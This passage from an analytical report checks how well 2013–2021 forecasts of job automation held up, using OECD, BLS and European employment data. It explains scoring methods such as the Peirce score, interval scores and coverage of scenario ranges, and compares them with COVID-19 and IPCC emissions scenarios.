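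Comparing occupations from the same end of the index removes some of that problem. At the top end, the high-risk occupations lost 11% on average, excluding models, while the low-risk ones gained 2%. The losers include telemarketers, switchboard operators and proofreaders, who do very routine office work. At the bottom end, the high-risk occupations lost 3%, but the low-risk group has only four members, two of them surgeons or dentists, so its 27% gain means very little. The top-end comparison supports Frey and Osborne's order, though here too the routine-work categories would have given the same order.

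Wage growth did not follow the risk ranking. Without adjusting for inflation, average wages rose by 26% in the high-risk group, 21% in the moderate-risk group and 22% in the low-risk group. One occupation, models, also inflates the high-risk figure because its wages more than doubled. Broady and colleagues advise against treating such scores as a one-dimensional forecast of job loss, and they did not try to separate automation from other causes.

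### Scores for AI alone

The AI exposure scores don't predict whether the effect will be positive or negative, so researchers can only test for a link in either direction. Up to 2019, American researchers found no link between exposure and employment, while European data showed a mildly positive one.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2020), in *AI and Jobs*, combined nearly all online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 onwards with employment data. The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, lists the three exposure scores they used: Felten, Raj and Seamans's measure, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock's suitability for machine learning, and Webb's patent measure. The study found no discernible relationship between exposure and growth in employment or wages across occupations or industries. The more exposed workplaces did advertise fewer jobs outside AI, but this effect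 was too small to show in the totals. Felten, Raj and Seamans had also found no link between their score and American employment, although wages rose faster in the exposed occupations, mainly those that were well paid or needed software skills.

Georgieff and Hyee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, applied the Felten score to 23 OECD countries. They compared 36 occupations within each country from 2012 to 2019, controlling for exposure to software, robots, trade and offshoring, and found no clear link with employment overall. They then split the sample into thirds by how many workers used a computer. In the third with the most computer use, more exposed occupations grew faster. In the third with the least, there was some evidence that average hours fell more in exposed occupations. They suggest that workers with digital skills can hand some tasks to AI and move on to more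 valuable ones. The employment link deserves some caution because it appeared in only one third of the sample and not in the whole, but the American wage results gave them a reason to look there.

Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe*, found that more exposed occupations tended to gain employment share across the whole sample. They ranked combinations of occupation and sector in 16 European countries by exposure and followed their shares of employment from 2011 to 2019. Ranking 25 percentiles higher was associated with a rise in employment share of 4.3% on the Felten score and 2.6% on Webb's. The figures were 6.6% and 3.1% among occupations with the most educated workers, and there was no significant link among the rest.

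Webb's and Felten's scores barely agree on which occupations are exposed, with a rank correlation of only 0.20. Webb's score puts livestock farmers at the top and university teachers at the bottom, while Felten's puts mathematicians and statisticians at the top and cleaners at the bottom. The scores were built from different material and agree on the sign of the relationship with growth, but this is not independent confirmation, because two rankings that differ this much can both be associated with growth only if other factors explain much of the association.

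The result for Webb's score also depends on the method. When Albanesi and colleagues compared the 40 most exposed occupations with the 40 least exposed, the least exposed gained more employment share. The positive link appears in the regression, which compares occupations within the same sector. Both methods agree on Felten's score.

Professionals account for most of the European finding, which probably explains why Georgieff and Hyee found less with the same Felten score in many of the same countries. If professional jobs were growing for reasons that had little to do with AI, a score that ranks professionals as highly exposed will appear to predict growth. Some of Georgieff and Hyee's regressions avoid this problem by comparing occupations only within broad groups.

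On average across occupations, 0.24% of American job postings mentioned AI skills in 2019, up from 0.10% in 2012. Job postings miss firms that bought AI from outside, but on any reading adoption was at an early stage. Anyone who used the Felten score in 2012 to predict which jobs AI would soon destroy would have been wrong about Europe, and would have done worse than someone who used Frey and Osborne's ranking. The lack of a link between exposure and employment growth in America, and the positive link in Europe, are therefore weak evidence of what will happen to these occupations once most employers use AI.

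## Did the occupations marked for decline shrink?

Most occupations that automation research rated as at risk kept growing. In the 21 countries the OECD studied, 14 of the 19 occupational groups at highest risk had more workers in 2019 than in 2012. In the United States, 14 of 26 occupations writers had cited as vulnerable to robots or AI grew between 2008 and 2018.

Most occupations grow in most decades, so growth in the occupations marked for decline does not by itself show that the forecasts failed. A fairer check is whether those occupations shrank more often than occupations that carried no warning.

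### Hits, misses and false alarms

Once a checker has decided which occupations count as marked for decline, every occupation falls into one of four cells:

| | Shrank | Grew |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | Hit | False alarm |
| Not marked | Miss | Correct all-clear |

The obvious grade is accuracy, the share of occupations that are hits or correct all-clears. It misleads when decline is rare. In 1884 John Finley, a US Army weather observer, published tornado forecasts that were right 96.6% of the time. A critic pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a better grade that same year:

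Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

False-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct all-clears)

Peirce score = hit rate − false-alarm rate

A perfect set of marks scores 1. Marking nothing scores 0. Marking everything also scores 0, because both rates are then 100%. Finley scored 0.52.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports figures for Frey and Osborne's classifier that amount to a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, for a high Peirce score of 0.75. These results measure how well the classifier matched the Oxford workshop's own 70 labels, not how well it predicted changes in employment.

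### The OECD's 19 riskiest groups

The policy brief by Georgieff and Milanez is a convenient example because it ranks 38 occupational groups by both risk and growth. A checker could mark the riskier half for decline, although the OECD's risk figures were not predictions that any group would shrink.

The sources differ on which groups shrank. The text of the brief lists six: sales workers, metalworkers, craft and printing workers, "other clerical support workers", skilled farm workers, and skilled forestry, fishing and hunting workers. In the brief's chart of growth, however, the skilled forestry group is fourteenth from the bottom, and agricultural, forestry and fishery labourers are in the bottom six instead. Quintini's (2021) conference slides, *Technological Change and the Labor Market*, show the same bottom six as the chart. Hyee lists five shrinking groups, including the skilled forestry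 workers but not the sales workers.

The brief also describes all six as high risk, but its own chart ranks sales workers 20th out of 38 for risk, just below the average.

Fortunately, the disagreement over forestry makes no difference to the score. Both of the candidates for the sixth place are in the riskier half, so five of the six shrinking groups carried a mark either way:

| | Shrank | Grew |
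|---|---|---|
| 19 riskiest groups | 5 | 14 |
| 19 safest groups | 1 | 18 |

Five of the six occupation groups that shrank had been marked for decline, a hit rate of 83%. So had 14 of the 32 that did not shrink, a false-alarm rate of 44%. The Peirce score, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is therefore about 0.40. The forecast was right for 23 of the 38 groups, or 61%, while a forecast that nothing would shrink would have been right for 32, or 84%. Using Hyee's list of five shrinking groups raises the Peirce score to 0.58, but accuracy is still only 63%, against 87% for a forecast that nothing would shrink.

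The marks were therefore informative, because about a quarter of the riskier groups shrank and only one of the 19 safer ones did. But predicting that a riskier group would shrink would have been wrong 14 times out of 19. A ministry could have used the marks to decide where to put retraining money, but a metalworker deciding whether to change careers would also have needed to know that most of the riskier groups did not shrink.

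### Could it be luck?

Six shrinking groups are very few, so the checker should ask how easily chance could produce the same table. The usual tool is a test by the economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann. It takes the accuracy of the marks, subtracts the accuracy that marks unrelated to the outcomes would achieve (50% in this example), and divides by the standard error of the difference. For a two-by-two table, the result is very close to:

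Test statistic ≈ Peirce score × √(n × s(1 − s) / (m(1 − m)))

Here n is the number of occupations, s is the share that shrank, and m is the share marked for decline. The OECD example has n = 38, s = 0.16 and m = 0.5, which gives 1.8. A value above 1.64 would occur by chance only 5% of the time, so the marks appear to pass the test.

The pass is doubtful because the test is an approximation meant for larger samples. An exact calculation gives a 9% chance that at least five of the six shrinking groups would fall in the riskier half of the 38 at random. Even that figure is too low, because it treats the groups as independent, and farmers and farm labourers tend to have good and bad years together.

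For comparison, the BLS's projections for 1984–95 correctly projected about a third of the declines, with a false-alarm rate of 7%, so their Peirce score was only 0.25. But with 348 occupations, the test statistic is about 6, which practically rules out luck.

### Where to draw the line

Marking exactly half the groups was an arbitrary choice, and the score is sensitive to it. The table uses the order in the brief's charts.

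| Groups marked | Hits (of 6) | False alarms (of 32) | Peirce score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| 6 riskiest | 0 | 6 | −0.19 | 68% |
| 10 riskiest | 1 | 9 | −0.11 | 63% |
| 15 riskiest | 5 | 10 | 0.52 | 71% |
| 19 riskiest | 5 | 14 | 0.40 | 61% |

The groups at the top of the risk ranking, such as food preparation assistants, assemblers and machine operators, did not shrink. The declines came further down, among metalworkers, printers and clerks. Other clerical support workers had the steepest fall, 13.5%, but ranked only 15th for risk. If the text of the brief is right about skilled forestry workers, who rank second for risk, marking the six riskiest groups for decline scores 0.01 instead of −0.19, which is still no better than guessing.

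Reporting only the row for 15 groups would make the estimates look good, while reporting only the row for six would make them look useless. A checker should choose the cut-off before looking at the outcomes, or publish the whole table. None of the cut-offs is more accurate than predicting that nothing shrinks.

### Falling behind without shrinking

A milder claim is that riskier occupations will grow more slowly than average. Of the 38 groups, 24 grew by less than the 12% average, and 15 of those were in the riskier half, compared with four of the 14 faster-growing groups. That gives a hit rate of 63%, a false-alarm rate of 29% and a Peirce score of 0.34, a little below the score for outright decline.

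Accuracy looks much better, at 66%, when the question is whether a group lagged rather than shrank, because lagging was common and shrinking was rare. A forecast that every group would lag would have been 63% accurate. Chance would produce a result at least as good as 66% about 5% of the time.

For workers, slower-than-average growth is different from decline. An occupation that grows by 5% while the average grows by 12% may not lay anyone off, though it will have fewer openings for newcomers. In the OECD's data, employment of cleaners, drivers and building workers grew, but more slowly than average. In 2012 it would have been accurate to warn these workers that other jobs would grow faster, but not that their own would disappear.

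### The examples that writers chose

Much writing on automation argues from examples such as truck drivers, cashiers and radiologists. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Handel checked what had happened to the occupations used as examples in widely cited works. Handel divided the 27 that BLS figures cover into 10 that earlier computing had barely affected, such as truck drivers, cleaners and surgeons, and 17 that older software had already affected, such as cashiers, telemarketers and programmers.

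| | Growth, 1999–2009 | Growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten occupations newly exposed to robots and AI | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| 17 occupations already affected by older software | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| All US jobs | 10.5% | 6.6% |

Handel reasons that if AI and robots had brought a break with the past, the newly exposed occupations should have declined after 2008, and those facing both old and new technology should have declined fastest. But the newly exposed occupations grew twice as fast as the average. Those facing both lagged by 3.9 points, but they had already lagged by 3.4 points in the earlier decade. The figures for the two decades come from different BLS data sets, so the half-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

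Counting occupations gives the same picture. Public relations specialists have no separate figure for 2008–18, which leaves 26 occupations to follow. Eleven of them shrank in the earlier decade and 12 in the later one. Over 1999–2018, about 42% of all American occupations shrank, so the writers' examples, at 46%, did so about as often as occupations picked at random. (Handel's text puts the number of declines among the 17 at 11, but the table beneath it has nine. Eleven is the number that grew more slowly than average.)

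Some of the occupations marked for decline grew instead. In 2012 a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine that could reportedly make 350 hamburgers an hour, and some observers thought fast-food employment might fall by 25–50% by about 2030. The number of fast-food and counter workers rose by 30% between 2008 and 2018. The number of interpreters and translators rose by 49% in the same decade, despite progress in machine translation.

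The forecast for radiologists is harder to judge. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted very poor job prospects for them over the next five to ten years. American Medical Association figures show that the number of radiologists in patient care rose 30%, from 28,444 in 2000 to 37,068 in 2019, though their share of all physicians fell from 4.55% in 2010 to 4.26% in 2019. Handel concludes that rapid replacement was unlikely, which seems right, but the figures stop in 2019 and can't settle a forecast about 2021 to 2026.

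Handel's broader conclusion, that the examples did not show any general acceleration of job losses, holds up well. A few declines did get steeper, going from −37% to −51% for telemarketers, −30% to −41% for programmers, and −20% to −28% for journalists. But BLS researchers attributed the telemarketers' decline mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, and the projected decline in programmers mostly to offshoring. Journalism had been losing readers and advertising to the internet for years.

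### Right direction, wrong size

The same 26 occupations can be used to check the BLS projections for 2008–18. The agency expected six of them to shrink, and four did. Twelve shrank in all, so it correctly predicted a third of the declines, almost exactly its hit rate for 1984–95. Two of the 14 that grew were false alarms, which makes the Peirce score 0.19.

Even the hits were often hits in name only:

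| Occupation | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Welders | −2.3% | −0.9% |

The projections for telemarketers and programmers were right about the direction of change but understated the losses. The telemarketer projection implied a loss of about 38,000 jobs, but the occupation lost 174,000. The miss was larger for programmers, with 12,000 expected losses and 176,000 actual ones. A college that cut its programming courses by 3% based on the projection would have been badly prepared.

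Programmers are also hard to score because the result depends on which category is used. Their number fell by 176,000, while the number of software engineers working on applications rose by 429,000. Programmers and both of the BLS's categories of software engineer together grew by 21% over the decade. Some of the apparent decline may be a change in what employers called the people who write code.

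All the cited occupations together grew by 7.5%, close to the projected 7.8%, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The BLS had expected 19,000 fewer freight and stock labourers, but the economy added 637,000, probably because of e-commerce. The BLS had also expected 375,000 more retail salespersons, but the economy added only 22,000.

Handel is too generous in taking the good total as a sign that the projections for 2019–29 do not systematically understate future losses. Of the 12 occupations that shrank in 2008–18, 11 did worse than the BLS had projected, though this is partly because choosing occupations that shrank favours those that fell short of expectations. But the BLS then projected that the number of telemarketers would fall by only 14% in 2019–29, after earlier falls of 37% and 51%. Its employer survey showed a further fall of 51% by 2024, halfway through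 the period.

Writers on automation also got sizes wrong, usually in the other direction. One source that Handel quotes claimed that tax software was doing the work of "hundreds of thousands of human tax preparers", though the number of dedicated tax preparers never reached 100,000.

### What a list of losers leaves out

The BLS projections can be given a Peirce score because the agency projects every occupation, including those it expects to grow. The writers listed only occupations they expected to decline, which fills just the top row of the four-cell table, with 12 hits and 14 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of all growing occupations that were marked for decline, so calculating it also requires knowing which growing occupations the writers thought were safe, and they named none. The hit rate can't be calculated either, because nobody knows which of the other shrinking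 occupations the writers would have missed. Their examples therefore can't be given a Peirce score.

Counting every occupation outside the list as unmarked would credit the writers with predictions they didn't make. Someone who mentions truck drivers as an example has not claimed that several hundred other occupations are safe.

Formal models can leave the same gap. *Being Automated or Not?* (2022) uses a neural network to estimate each occupation's automation risk. It reports that 76% of the occupations the BLS projected to decline had a risk above 50%, and treats this as evidence that the method works. But a model that rated every occupation above 50% would score 100% on this measure. The paper also tests the model against BLS projections instead of actual outcomes, and BLS projections caught only about a third of actual declines in the two periods above. The model rated computer programmers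 below 50%.

Handel lists the 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018, and only two of them, telemarketers and programmers, are also among the writers' examples. Together, the 30 occupations shrank by 61%. The other 28 include data entry keyers, sewing machine operators, typists and switchboard operators, whose jobs went mainly to older machines, ordinary office software or factories abroad. Writers interested in AI had little reason to mention them, but a reader who used the examples to find where jobs were disappearing would have looked in the wrong places.

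The 2008 to 2018 data are also a weak test of the examples, because that decade began five years before Frey and Osborne published. Anyone writing in 2013 could see that telemarketing employment had shrunk by more than a third between 1999 and 2009, so naming it as an example took no foresight. Flat or rising employment before 2013 is equally weak evidence against a forecast about technology that few employers had yet bought.

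The OECD example has a similar defect. Nedelkoska and Quintini published their estimates in 2018, using a survey from 2012, and the employment data run from 2012 to 2019. Most of the growth they were supposed to predict had therefore happened before publication, although the workshop labels behind the estimates date from 2013. Coelli and Borland's window of 2013 to 2018 is better, but five years is short for a forecast covering "a decade or two".

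## Did the published ranges contain what happened?

Some of the automation work of 2013–2021 gave a low case and a high case instead of a single figure. A range is easier to get right than a single number, because the outcome only has to fall somewhere inside it. Coverage measures how often that happens:

Coverage = outcomes that fell inside their range / all outcomes with a range

A forecaster can score well on coverage just by giving wide ranges. The table below uses the same five American occupations as the earlier test of rankings and adds ranges for 2019 to 2024 from two invented forecasters.

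| Occupation | Actual change | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −51% | −40% to −20% | −60% to +60% |
| Dishwashers | −8% | −15% to +5% | −60% to +60% |
| Customer service representatives | −7% | −20% to 0% | −60% to +60% |
| Management analysts | +26% | 0% to +20% | −60% to +60% |
| Writers and authors | +4% | −10% to +10% | −60% to +60% |

Forecaster A's ranges contain three of the five outcomes, or 60%. Forecaster B's contain all five, but B gives the same range for telemarketers and management analysts. B scores higher on coverage alone, and could do so in almost any comparison by widening its range.

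### Charging for width

Statisticians deal with this by adding a charge for width. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, describes how the Delphi group, which ran a hub for American COVID-19 forecasts, used the interval score to compare teams of modellers. For a range from l to u:

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome fell outside the range)

Lower scores are better. α (alpha) is the share of outcomes that the forecaster expects to fall outside the range, so an 80% range has an α of 0.2. Each point by which the outcome falls outside such a range adds 10 points to the score.

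In the formula, α determines how heavily a miss is penalized relative to width. Raising the top of a range by one point always adds one point to the penalty for width, and it takes 2/α points off the penalty for a miss whenever the outcome lies above the range. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score only while the chance of an outcome above it exceeds α/2. At 80% confidence, the forecaster does best to leave a 10% chance above the range and a 10% chance below it.

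The average scores of the two forecasters depend heavily on the confidence level:

| Stated confidence | Cost per point missed | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 33.6 | 120 |
| 80% | 10 | 54 | 120 |
| 95% | 40 | 156 | 120 |

A scores better at the 50% and 80% confidence levels, B scores better at 95%, and the two tie at about 93%. Scenario writers don't give a confidence level, so the checker's choice of one may determine which scores better. National Grid claimed that its energy scenarios together contained the true future. Taken literally, that means 100% confidence, which makes α zero and the penalty for any miss infinite.

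### Comparing ranges without a confidence level

One workaround is to publish coverage and width together, such as 60% coverage at a width of 20 points for A and 100% at 120 points for B. One set of ranges is clearly better only if it covers at least as much with no more width, so often neither set is clearly better. Readers can at least see that B's full coverage came with ranges six times as wide as A's.

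A checker can also compare the ranges with a uniform forecast of the same width. Forecaster A's ranges are all 20 points wide. A forecast of −10% to +10% for every occupation would also have covered three of the five, so A's 60% coverage doesn't show skill. But A's misses were much smaller, totaling 17 points against 57 for the uniform forecast, so A would have the better interval score at any confidence level.

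A single range for every occupation has to be wide to cover most of them. In Handel's data on how fast American occupations normally change, a range of −30% to +30% per decade would have covered 69% of occupations, and −50% to +50% would have covered 89% of occupations and 96% of jobs.

A study whose ten-year ranges were 60 percentage points wide and contained the actual change for 69% of occupations would have done no better than predicting "up or down by 30%" for every occupation. A fair baseline for a 2013 forecast would use only data available by then, so it would have to cut off Handel's record some years earlier.

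### Why 700 occupations are not 700 tests

Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations, but these provide less evidence than 702 independent tests would, because occupations tend to miss their forecasts together. When restaurants closed in 2020, cooks, waiters and dishwashers all lost work. Total employment also grew about twice as fast as the BLS had projected for 2014–24, which would have pushed most occupations above their projected numbers.

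Statisticians estimate how many independent tests a group of related ones is worth:

Effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of occupations and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. With an illustrative ρ of 0.05, 700 occupations are equivalent to about 19 independent tests (700 / 35.95). Adding more occupations barely helps, because that number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

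The number of independent tests affects how strongly low coverage points to overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% confidence ranges, and they contain the actual outcome for only 65% of occupations. With 700 independent tests, the standard error of the coverage is 1.5 percentage points, so the forecaster was clearly overconfident. With 19 tests, the standard error is 9 points, and the shortfall could be bad luck.

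Measuring each occupation's share of total jobs removes the error that comes from misjudging the size of the whole economy. Related occupations, such as restaurant jobs, still share errors. A checker can allow for this by treating each family of occupations as a single case. No adjustment can make up for having only one decade to test, with one pandemic in it.

### Ranges of probabilities

Scenario writers who refuse to give a single probability might agree to give a range, called an imprecise probability, such as a 20–30% chance that the number of cashiers will fall. A good way to score these ranges would solve much of the problem with scenarios, but the theory is discouraging.

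Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, adapted the Brier score to ranges by using whichever end of the range gives the lower penalty. For a forecast of a 60–80% chance that an occupation shrinks, the penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it shrinks and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0–100% gets a penalty of zero either way, so the least informative forecast gets the best possible score. They therefore compared each forecast only with others that were at least as precise. They also proved that no single-number score for ranges makes the honest report the forecaster's one best choice, as the Brier score does for single probabilities.

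Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove an even more negative version of this result: if an honest report is never to have a worse expected score than another report, the score must be the same whatever the forecaster reports. Someone who believes the chance is between 60% and 80% has no single expected penalty to minimise. One report may look better than another if the chance is 60% and worse if it is 80%, and the forecaster has no way to choose between them.

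Their solution is for the person using the forecast to say in advance how a range will lead to a decision, for instance by averaging it or by planning for the worst case. To get a fully honest forecast, the user has to announce several possible rules with their odds and draw one at random after the forecaster has reported. That could work between a ministry and its advisers, but not for a public report that came out ten years ago.

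Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, also think that an imprecise forecast can be judged only relative to a particular decision and a model of how the data arise. They find that the imprecise forecast with the best score may not be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities may not match how often things happen. For single probabilities, the goals of scoring well and being calibrated agree. The philosophers Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use the impossibility result to argue that it is inconsistent to hold both that accuracy makes beliefs rational and that beliefs should be ranges.

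*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) provides a weaker test, which counts a set of imprecise forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If a forecaster gives each of ten occupations a 30–50% chance of shrinking, between three and five of them should shrink. A forecaster who always answers "0–100%" also passes, so this test, like coverage, needs a check on the width of the ranges.

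### How the COVID-19 scenarios did

Epidemiologists have carried out one of the most thorough checks of scenario ranges. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to a year ahead under four scenarios. Most rounds combined a low and a high setting for each of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread. The hub's members assessed their own projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023).

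They tested the assumptions separately from the results. Of the 28 uncertain factors in the 14 rounds, 19 could be compared with data, and the actual value fell between the low and high settings for 14 of those. In the rounds that gave vaccine uptake month by month, actual uptake fell between the settings in 55% of weeks, with individual rounds ranging from 12% to 100%. In half of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated took over, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

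Howerton and colleagues tested only the scenarios closest to what happened, and only for the weeks before an unforeseen variant became dominant, which left 31% of the material. Even in that subset, the teams' combined 95% ranges contained only 78–80% of outcomes, depending on whether they concerned cases, admissions or deaths. Individual teams were far more overconfident, and their ranges typically contained only 40–42%.

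The combined projections were still useful, even though their 95% intervals contained only 79% of the observed values. On a version of the interval score averaged over many confidence levels, they beat a forecast of no change by 46% for cases, 39% for admissions and 58% for deaths. The projections could be scored this way because the teams had assigned probabilities to the outcomes within each scenario, though not to the scenarios themselves.

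Choosing the closest scenarios afterwards involves judgment, and Howerton and Lessler warn that it isn't clear how close to reality a scenario must be. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the scenarios and weeks picked as closest to reality did not have the best scores, so some projections were probably right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues also checked how much the scores depended on particular weeks. To account for related errors across states, they left out one week at a time for every location together instead of treating each state's week as a separate test.

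### How the emissions scenarios did

Climate researchers have been publishing scenarios for long enough to test them over decades. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compared four generations of emissions scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, with actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry up to 2018.

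| Scenario set | Global emissions to 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Above the range after 2000 |
| 1992 | Inside the range |
| 2000 | Inside the range |
| 2017 (no new climate policy) | Inside the range |

The upper end of the 1990 set's range was too low because the set had no real high-emissions scenario. Its highest one resembled what later sets called "middle of the road". The 2017 set's pass is weaker evidence than the other two because the comparison covers little more than a decade.

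The verdict also depends on when someone checks, and a check in 2007 could have reached the opposite conclusion from a check of the same scenarios in 2017. Emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012, and some researchers argued at the time that they were growing faster than even the most fossil-heavy scenarios projected. Growth then fell below 1% a year from 2013 to 2016, which brought emissions back to the middle of the ranges.

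The 1992 and 2000 sets underestimated emissions growth outside the OECD, while OECD emissions came in below the whole range of the 2000 set. These large errors partly cancelled out in the global total. The 1992 scenarios also had non-fossil energy growing by 2.8–4.9% a year, but it grew by 1.7%. Pedersen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the scenarios captured the global trend, but the scenarios would have been a poor guide for a company planning wind farms.

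The seven newest emissions scenarios lead to warming of 1.6–3.3°C by 2100, compared with 1.5–4.7°C for the previous generation, according to Hausfather (2026), *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. The designers dropped the old high end as implausible, partly because renewable energy had become so cheap. They give no probabilities and accept that the future may fall outside the range. Because the new range is about half as wide, it is more informative if it holds, but the outcome is more likely to fall outside it. It can't be tested yet, because the scenarios only begin to diverge after 2026. LMU Munich's *Global CO2 emissions reach record high in 2025* (2025) puts the rise in fossil emissions for 2025 at 1.1%, to a record 38.1 billion tonnes, which is compatible with all seven scenarios.

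### Testing the automation ranges

None of the four best candidates among the automation studies can be given a proper coverage score.

| Published figures | Has anyone measured the quantity? | Has the horizon passed? | Is the outcome inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2017: almost none to 30% of the world's working hours automated | No | No, 2030 | Unknown |
| UK Commission for Employment and Skills, 2014: four stories | No common quantity to measure | No, 2030 | Undefined |
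| World Economic Forum, 2016, 2018 and 2020: job totals | Only total employment, whatever the cause | Yes: 2020, 2022 and 2025 | No range to test |
| Two studies: 9% and 47% of US jobs at high risk | No | No fixed date | No outcome to compare |

McKinsey's range, with a midpoint of 15%, comes closest to being testable, but official statistics don't show how many hours of work have been automated. If software takes over a clerk's ten weekly hours of invoicing and the clerk spends them phoning customers instead, the statistics still show a full working week. Testing the range would require a survey of what people used to do and what machines now do for them. And because the range starts near zero, it can be wrong only if automation exceeds the upper end. Automation of either 2% or 28% of hours by 2030 would fall within it.

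The UK Commission's four scenarios don't form a range that an outcome could fall within, because they differ in growth, inequality, technology and policy all at once. One continues existing trends, with less job security for low-skilled workers. Another has a booming high-tech economy and a divided society. In the third, so much white-collar work is automated that the government steps in with a huge training programme. In the fourth, firms use technology to get by in a stagnant economy. A checker could test economic growth alone, but nearly any growth rate falls between stagnation and boom.

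Of the four sets of forecasts, only the World Economic Forum's has target dates that have all passed. In 2016 it expected 7.1 million jobs to disappear and 2 million to appear by 2020 across 15 large economies. In 2018 it expected 75 million to disappear and 133 million to appear by 2022, and in 2020 it expected 85 million to disappear and 97 million to appear by 2025. These are single totals with no range, so only an exact match would count as containing the outcome.

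Comparing their net figures with total employment is a weak test. The net loss of 5.1 million in the 2016 report was about 0.3% of the workers in those 15 economies, and American payrolls alone fell by more than 20 million in the spring of 2020. World employment did grow from 2018 to 2022 and from 2020 to 2025, as the later two reports expected, but it grows over most periods that don't end in a recession. Nobody has counted the jobs lost to automation.

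The 9% estimate comes from Arntz and colleagues and the 47% estimate from Frey and Osborne, though the two are often quoted together as if they were the low and high ends of one forecast. A range built from rival studies gets wider the more the researchers disagree, which also makes it more likely to contain the actual outcome.

One could loosely compare the range with the share of American jobs that shifted between occupations. That share was about 8.9% for 2012–22, just below the range, and about 10.6% for 2014–24, just inside it. But the shift had many causes, including the growth of home care and online shopping.

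## What employment counts leave out

Employment of personal care aides, an occupation Frey and Osborne rated high-risk, rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018. Even allowing for the BLS's wider count of home care employers, the rating would fail a test of whether employment rose or fell as predicted. It is harder to say whether the rating itself was wrong, because employment depends on demand for the work as well as on how much of it machines do.

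### How an automated occupation can grow

The number of jobs in an occupation is its output multiplied by the labour each unit of output takes. Automation cuts the labour per unit, and it can also raise output. Suppose that translating a contract takes ten hours and software takes over four of them. If the software is free and agencies pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 40%. What happens to employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), which is roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1%:

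Employment after / employment before = 0.6 × 0.6^(−ε) = 0.6^(1−ε)

| Elasticity | Change in orders | Change in translators' jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +29% | −23% |
| 1 | +67% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +115% | +29% |

Machines do the same share of the work in all three rows. If the software costs money and the price falls by only 30%, the elasticity of demand must be at least 1.4 to keep employment from falling. None of the 2013–2021 automation estimates that rank occupations includes a measure of demand, so they could not distinguish these cases.

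Workers also move to other tasks. The translators still have six hours of work on each contract, but some may now spend that time checking the software's output or talking to the client. David Autor has long argued that when machines take over part of a job, the remaining parts often become more valuable. The people doing the job can also change. The number of bank tellers kept growing after cash machines arrived, but some of the new tellers may have replaced earlier ones who had not adapted.

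New tasks are a third route. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe automation as displacing labour from some tasks, while new tasks, which people at first do better than machines, bring labour back in. When the new tasks belong to a different occupation, as they often do, total employment recovers but the automated occupation still shrinks. For example, the number of programmers fell while the number of software engineers multiplied.

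Some evidence suggests that the demand effect is at work with AI. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, compared French firms before and after they adopted AI and found that employment and sales rose. Employment also grew in occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable by AI. It rose where firms used AI for computer security but fell where they used it for administrative processes. However, firms that adopt AI may take customers and staff from rivals that do not, so growth at those firms need not mean that an occupation grew overall.

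Personal care aides are a simpler case, since machines took over little of their work in those years and demand for care grew. If robots had done a fifth of that work by 2018, there would still have been about 1.6 million aides, 40% more than in 2013, and the result on the direction test would have been the same miss.

Labour needed per unit of output, such as hours of care per client, would match Frey and Osborne's claim more closely. In the translators' example, this measure falls by 40% whatever the elasticity. However, statistical agencies mostly publish such figures by industry and seldom by occupation.

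### Decline with other causes

The opposite error is to credit a forecast for a decline that machines did not cause. Telemarketing lost jobs to "do not call" registries, for example, and some programming work moved abroad, where people still do it.

When a shop closes because its customers now buy from a website, software takes the payments that a cashier used to take, though no machine has taken over the till. Anyone scoring a scenario has to decide whether that counts as automation, preferably before looking at what happened to cashiers.

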